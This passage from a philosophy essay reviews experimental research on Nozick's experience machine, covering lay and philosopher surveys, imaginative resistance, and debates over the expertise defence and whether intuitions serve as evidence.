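An economic experiment without a machine comes closer to measuring the size of w. Nobody can knowingly choose between two outcomes and also remain ignorant of which one they got, so Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Red or Blue Pill?*, had participants choose for someone else. Participants knew that a man called Alex would receive two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Alvin Roth, containing either handwritten notes to him from Milgrom and Roth or fake notes. Alex wanted the real notes, but neither he nor anyone else would be able to tell the difference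 by looking.

Participants then answered twelve questions about which books Alex should get. In most of them, choosing the fake notes would also give him between $1 and $50. Participants answered the questions once assuming he would learn which notes he had, and once assuming he would not. The plan was to recruit 1,500 people. Arrieta and Bolte's *Forecasting experimental participants' value for satisfying preferences when beliefs are fixed* (2023), which invited outsiders to predict the results, describes the experiment as incentivised, meaning that participants' choices could have real consequences.

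The rising sums help with the freebie problem. Someone who picks the real notes when they are free but gives them up for a dollar may only be playing safe. But a person who turns down $25 on Alex's behalf clearly thinks the real notes matter even if Alex never finds out.

Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* found that 42% of participants treated welfare as independent of what Alex believed, 22% treated it as fixed by his beliefs alone, and 29% cared about both beliefs and reality. So about 71% gave some weight to what was true. This is evidence that most people don't think about welfare the way mental state theories do, and it is harder to dismiss as an idle answer to a strange story because the stakes were real. But having genuine notes in a book is a very small part of living in contact with reality, and people might care about the notes without caring much about the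 rest. Some participants may also have thought it was wrong to ignore Alex's wishes or let him have a fake, which is a moral reason rather than a judgement about his welfare.

### Pleasure and nothing else

Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that Nozick's machine was never a good test of hedonism, because it offers much more than pleasure. Its users can have a rich and varied life in which they pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. People who accept the machine may want these things as well as pleasure, so even if a large majority accepted it, that would not show that they were hedonists.

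Her own machine produces a constant high, like that of heroin, without a virtual world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she asked people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to such a machine, and then asked whether this was "a good future that we should desire to achieve". Only 5.3% said yes.

Inglis concludes that most people are not satisfied with hedonism, but her question makes this hard to establish. Whether we should want a future for everyone is a moral question, and someone could answer no while believing that each person in the machines would be very well off. Inglis included everyone to keep moral concerns out, but according to the encyclopedia, doing so may have introduced them. Some respondents may have imagined that endless pleasure without any events would become boring, in which case they were not imagining constant pleasure.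 The resemblance to heroin may have disgusted others.

Her result also bears on a different question from Rowland's. A person might refuse her machine because it offers no music, conversation or ideas, yet happily accept simulated versions of all three. That person rejects hedonism but may still hold a broader mental state theory.

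## Imaginative resistance and the expertise defence

Some of Inglis's respondents may not have imagined her machine as she described it. People can make the same mistake with Nozick's machine, in which case their refusal is poor evidence that they value reality. Philosophers writing about the machine distinguish two such mistakes. Imaginative resistance means failing to accept a stipulated part of the scenario, as when people worry that the machine will break down despite the guarantee that it works. Overactive imagination means adding features that are not in the scenario. For example, a reader who pictures the film *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved humanity, has a reason to refuse that is not part of Nozick's description.

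In the experience machine literature, imaginative resistance includes doubts about whether a device would work. The term has a narrower meaning in aesthetics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* discusses readers who readily accept flying cars and talking mice but balk when an author presents slavery or the killing of baby girls as morally right.

### What people wrote when they refused

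Weijers asked his students to explain their choices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused Nozick's original machine (about 22 of 66) gave reasons that showed imaginative resistance, and 10% (about 7) gave reasons that showed overactive imagination. Weijers counted it as resistance, for example, when students overlooked how surprising their experiences would seem from inside the machine. He counted it as overactive imagination when they called the machine "scary or unnatural". Another eight gave uninformative reasons.

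Mistakes of these kinds do not explain why most students chose reality. Without the roughly 29 students who made them, about 37 of the remaining 50, or 74%, still did. This calculation is biased towards the machine, because it removes students who refused for bad reasons but keeps every student who accepted, including any who misread the scenario just as badly by expecting to meet their real friends inside.

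Some of the coding is also debatable. According to the encyclopedia, "unnatural" should not count as a mistake, because one of Nozick's reasons for refusing was that the machine confines its users to a man-made world. A student who wrote that word may have been making Nozick's point briefly.

Worries about other people are harder to classify. One of Weijers's students wrote "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". Nozick tried to rule this out by letting others plug in too, but he did not say that they will, or that nobody will miss you. Someone who refuses because a partner would be sad does not contradict the 1974 text, but they are considering someone else's good when the argument needs a judgement about their own. Disbelieving a stipulated fact is different from failing to set a concern aside when told to. The encyclopedia compares the second problem to asking jurors to suspend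 their moral judgement in a sexual violence case because the perpetrator was mentally incapable. Jurors may understand this instruction but be unable to follow it.

Philosophers also resist Nozick's stipulations. Bramble argued that the machine could not supply all the pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence was too primitive in its language, facial expressions and gestures. But Nozick's 1989 version explicitly offers the experience of loving someone and being loved in return. Bramble also worried that erasing your memory of plugging in might replace your consciousness with a different one, which would in effect kill you. Buscicchi counts this as imaginative resistance too, because the scenario implies that you survive. That seems too strict, since Nozick himself called plugging in a "kind of suicide". Also, if every doubt about a thought experiment counted as a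 failure to imagine it, nobody could legitimately object that the case makes no sense.

As in Rowland's survey, students' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Weijers accepts this but suggests that the errors may partly cancel out, because other students were probably influenced by something irrelevant but couldn't put it into words. He has no evidence that the two groups are similar in size. His better reply is that readers who distrust the stated reasons can rely on his comparisons between scenarios, which do not depend on what anyone wrote.

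### The expertise defence

Almost all the evidence so far comes from students and people recruited online. Philosophers who find Nozick's argument convincing can reply that it never depended on the judgements of people like these. This reply is known as the expertise defence:

1. Surveys show that untrained people's judgements about the experience machine change with irrelevant details.
2. Philosophical training makes people much better at ignoring irrelevant details.
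3. The argument against hedonism relies on the judgements of trained philosophers.
4. So the surveys do not undermine the argument.

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, cites a common comparison with mathematics, where nobody distrusts professional mathematicians just because ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about infinite series.

Step 2 is an empirical claim. If it is true, philosophers should give steadier answers than lay people when an irrelevant detail changes, and make fewer of the imaginative mistakes described above. Critics doubted it even before anyone tested philosophers. People usually become experts by getting feedback, and Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues argued that philosophical training does not provide the right kind. For example, a philosopher who judges that life in the machine is bad never finds out whether the judgement was correct.

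Step 3 also has a drawback for the best-explanation version of the argument, which starts from what the vast majority of reasonable people prefer. Restricting the argument to philosophers replaces that majority with a small profession whose textbooks have long taught that the machine refutes hedonism. The encyclopedia suggests that this consensus may bias philosophers' answers.

When asked simply whether they would plug in, philosophers answer much as other people do. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 77% of those who answered the experience machine question said or leaned towards saying that they would not enter, and about 13% that they would. In the two surveys of non-philosophers, 71% and 84% refused. However, the philosophers were asked only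 "Experience machine (would you enter?)", with no scenario attached. Without Nozick's stipulations, some may have answered no because of their duties to others. In PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts*, the editors wonder whether they should have asked if entering would be rational.

### Testing philosophers on the machine

Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, gave philosophers and lay people several versions of the case and checked whether their answers were consistent. This design can show individuals changing their answers, which Weijers's could not because each student saw only one scenario. One version, called You, has the same structure as Nozick's original. Another asks about a stranger, described as a typical everyday person. Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, reports that Löhr took four possible biases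 from earlier work: judging differently for oneself and for others, status quo bias, imaginative resistance and overactive imagination.

The philosophers were more consistent than the lay people, but the encyclopedia describes the difference as slight. Geist says that a significant minority of philosophers gave inconsistent answers. Löhr also examined the reasons people gave for choosing reality, and found imaginative failures of one kind or the other in 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the lay people. If training protected philosophers from these mistakes, their figure should have been clearly lower.

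Among the philosophers' answers were "I cannot ignore my husband and son" and "Gf would be sad". The word "ignore" suggests that the first philosopher understood that family was supposed to be left out but refused to do so, which is different from misreading the case. Löhr concedes in his notes that his coding is somewhat crude. A reviewer had pointed out that it is difficult to tell whether people have imagined a scenario properly, and that combining the two kinds of failure may make this harder. Löhr replies that he only wanted to know whether people gave the kind of relevant reason one would expect from an expert, and a girlfriend's sadness is not that kind of reason.

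This reply is reasonable, and it supports the conclusion that philosophers answer questionnaires about as carelessly as everyone else. It is weaker evidence about how they reason in their published work, where referees would reject an answer like "Gf would be sad".

### Advising a stranger to plug in

Inconsistent answers can be hard to count, because someone who refuses the machine but advises a stranger to accept it may be applying the same values to two different lives. In the earlier formula, the value of a life is its pleasure plus a weight for reality. Suppose this weight is 2 and the machine offers 9 units of pleasure. If a respondent thinks her own life contains 8, she should refuse, because 8 + 2 is more than 9. If she thinks the stranger's life contains 6, she should advise him to accept, because 6 + 2 is less than 9.

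One of Löhr's reviewers similarly suggested that participants might imagine a stranger with little prospect of pleasure. Löhr answers that the scenario describes a typical person who is not suffering, so imagining a miserable one may be another failure of imagination. But the reviewer's point would still apply if participants imagined someone only somewhat less happy than they think they are themselves. As with Boris, they also don't know of any particular friends or plans in the stranger's life to weigh against the pleasure.

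People may also be answering different questions in the two cases. Hawkins would refuse the machine so that she could learn what became of the people she loves, but she could still advise a stranger purely on what would be good for him. Two answers conflict only if the respondent thinks the two lives are alike in every relevant way and answers the same question about both. Some of Löhr's participants probably did contradict themselves, but we cannot tell how many by counting mismatched answers. Consistency also does not guarantee good judgement, since someone could consistently reject every version because machines frighten them.

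The difference between oneself and others is harder to excuse in an experiment by Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich, which Rini discusses. They gave philosophers two moral dilemmas and varied only whether the philosophers imagined themselves or someone else in the situation. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The share of philosophers who thought the person in the dilemma was morally obliged to act was 25 to 27 percentage points higher when they imagined themselves as that person.

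### Philosophers already know the famous cases

Rini thinks results like these damage the expertise defence much less than they seem to. Philosophers have already thought about the trolley problem, taught it and perhaps published on it, so when they see it in a survey, it is natural for them to repeat the opinion they already hold. Lay people have to form a new judgement, so the two groups are doing different tasks. Even if philosophers' intuitions were as easily distorted as anyone else's, a small change in the survey should not alter an opinion they formed years ago, and it is puzzling that it sometimes does.

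Rini considers four explanations. Some participants may not have been real experts, some may have answered without paying attention, and some may have had no settled view and picked an answer because the survey required one. None of these would show that philosophers' considered judgements are unreliable. Fourth, some philosophers' views may change from one occasion to another. This would threaten the expertise defence only if those philosophers don't realise it, because someone who knows their view of a case is unstable can avoid building a theory on it. Rini recommends surveying the same philosophers at different times, asking how confident they are and letting them answer "not sure".

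Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) addressed several of these explanations in a later experiment. They tested whether philosophers' judgements depended on the order of the cases and on whether the wording emphasised gains or losses. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the problem. The effects persisted, and they were no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue or a stable opinion about it. Philosophers were also no less susceptible than other academics. Haste and unsettled opinions therefore do not easily explain the results, although participants may have misjudged how stable their opinions were.

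In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann report more mixed results from adapting five well-known biases to moral scenarios, for example by asking about the same choice in terms of people saved or people killed. Expert ethicists showed some of the biases but did slightly better than lay people in some cases, which is close to what Löhr found. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting participants in July 2026 for another study of philosophers' intuitions.

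Rini's objection applies to Löhr's study, with a complication. Most philosophers will know Nozick's version of the machine, but fewer will have thought about offering it to a stranger. They may remember their answer to Nozick's version and work out a new one for the stranger, so the two could easily differ. But familiarity does not explain the irrelevant reasons philosophers gave. Inattention is a more likely explanation, since a philosopher who has taught the case should know that Nozick asks readers to set their dependants aside.

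Kauppinen defends philosophers on different grounds in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, arguing that their expertise shows when they consider a case in its theoretical context. If so, their answers to isolated scenarios are a poor test of that expertise. This may well be right about careful work in ethics, but it doesn't justify the textbook use of the experience machine, where one reaction to one case is supposed to refute hedonism.

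### Does the argument use intuitions as evidence?

The expertise defence assumes that philosophers use intuitions as evidence and claims that theirs are better than other people's. Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, rejects the assumption, denying that philosophers treat the fact that something seems true as a reason to believe it. If they did, he argues, their work should contain inferences of the form "it seems that p, therefore p", but it contains reasons instead. One of his examples is Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on the trolley problem. When her friends disagreed with her about a version of the case, she looked for reasons to accept or reject each verdict rather than asking which intuition was more common or stronger.

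Herok applies this to Nozick as well. On his view, Nozick does not use the intuition that we should stay out of the machine as evidence that we should. In his doctoral thesis, Herok concludes that experimental philosophy is "largely pointless", because it tests intuitions that nobody was using as evidence.

If Nozick's case rests on reasons, they have to be good enough to persuade someone who does not already agree with him. Geist considers a closely related view and treats Nozick's three reasons for refusing as independent arguments, but finds none of them convincing. Hedonists can use Sidgwick's point about the pursuit of happiness to explain why people want to do things and not just experience doing them. The claim that a life in the machine would lack deeper meaning assumes that meaning cannot come from experiences alone, which a hedonist has no reason to grant. Without further support,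 these reasons seem to depend on readers finding them intuitively plausible. Andow (2021) adds a general objection to views like Herok's, that philosophers' use of intuitions as evidence would explain several features of philosophical practice that are otherwise puzzling.

Herok's position also leaves room for the argument that the surveys test. He accepts that an intuition can be evidence for something other than its own content, and he doesn't deny that Nozick uses people's reluctance to plug in as evidence against psychological hedonism. In the best-explanation argument, that reluctance is similarly evidence that people care about reality for its own sake, which is in turn evidence that reality is good for them. Herok doubts that philosophers discussing cases argue like this, because they rarely compare rival explanations. That may be true of the passage from Plato that he analyses, but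 the recent debate about the experience machine consists largely of such comparisons. Anyone who now uses the best-explanation argument needs to know how many people refuse the machine and why, whatever Nozick intended in 1974.
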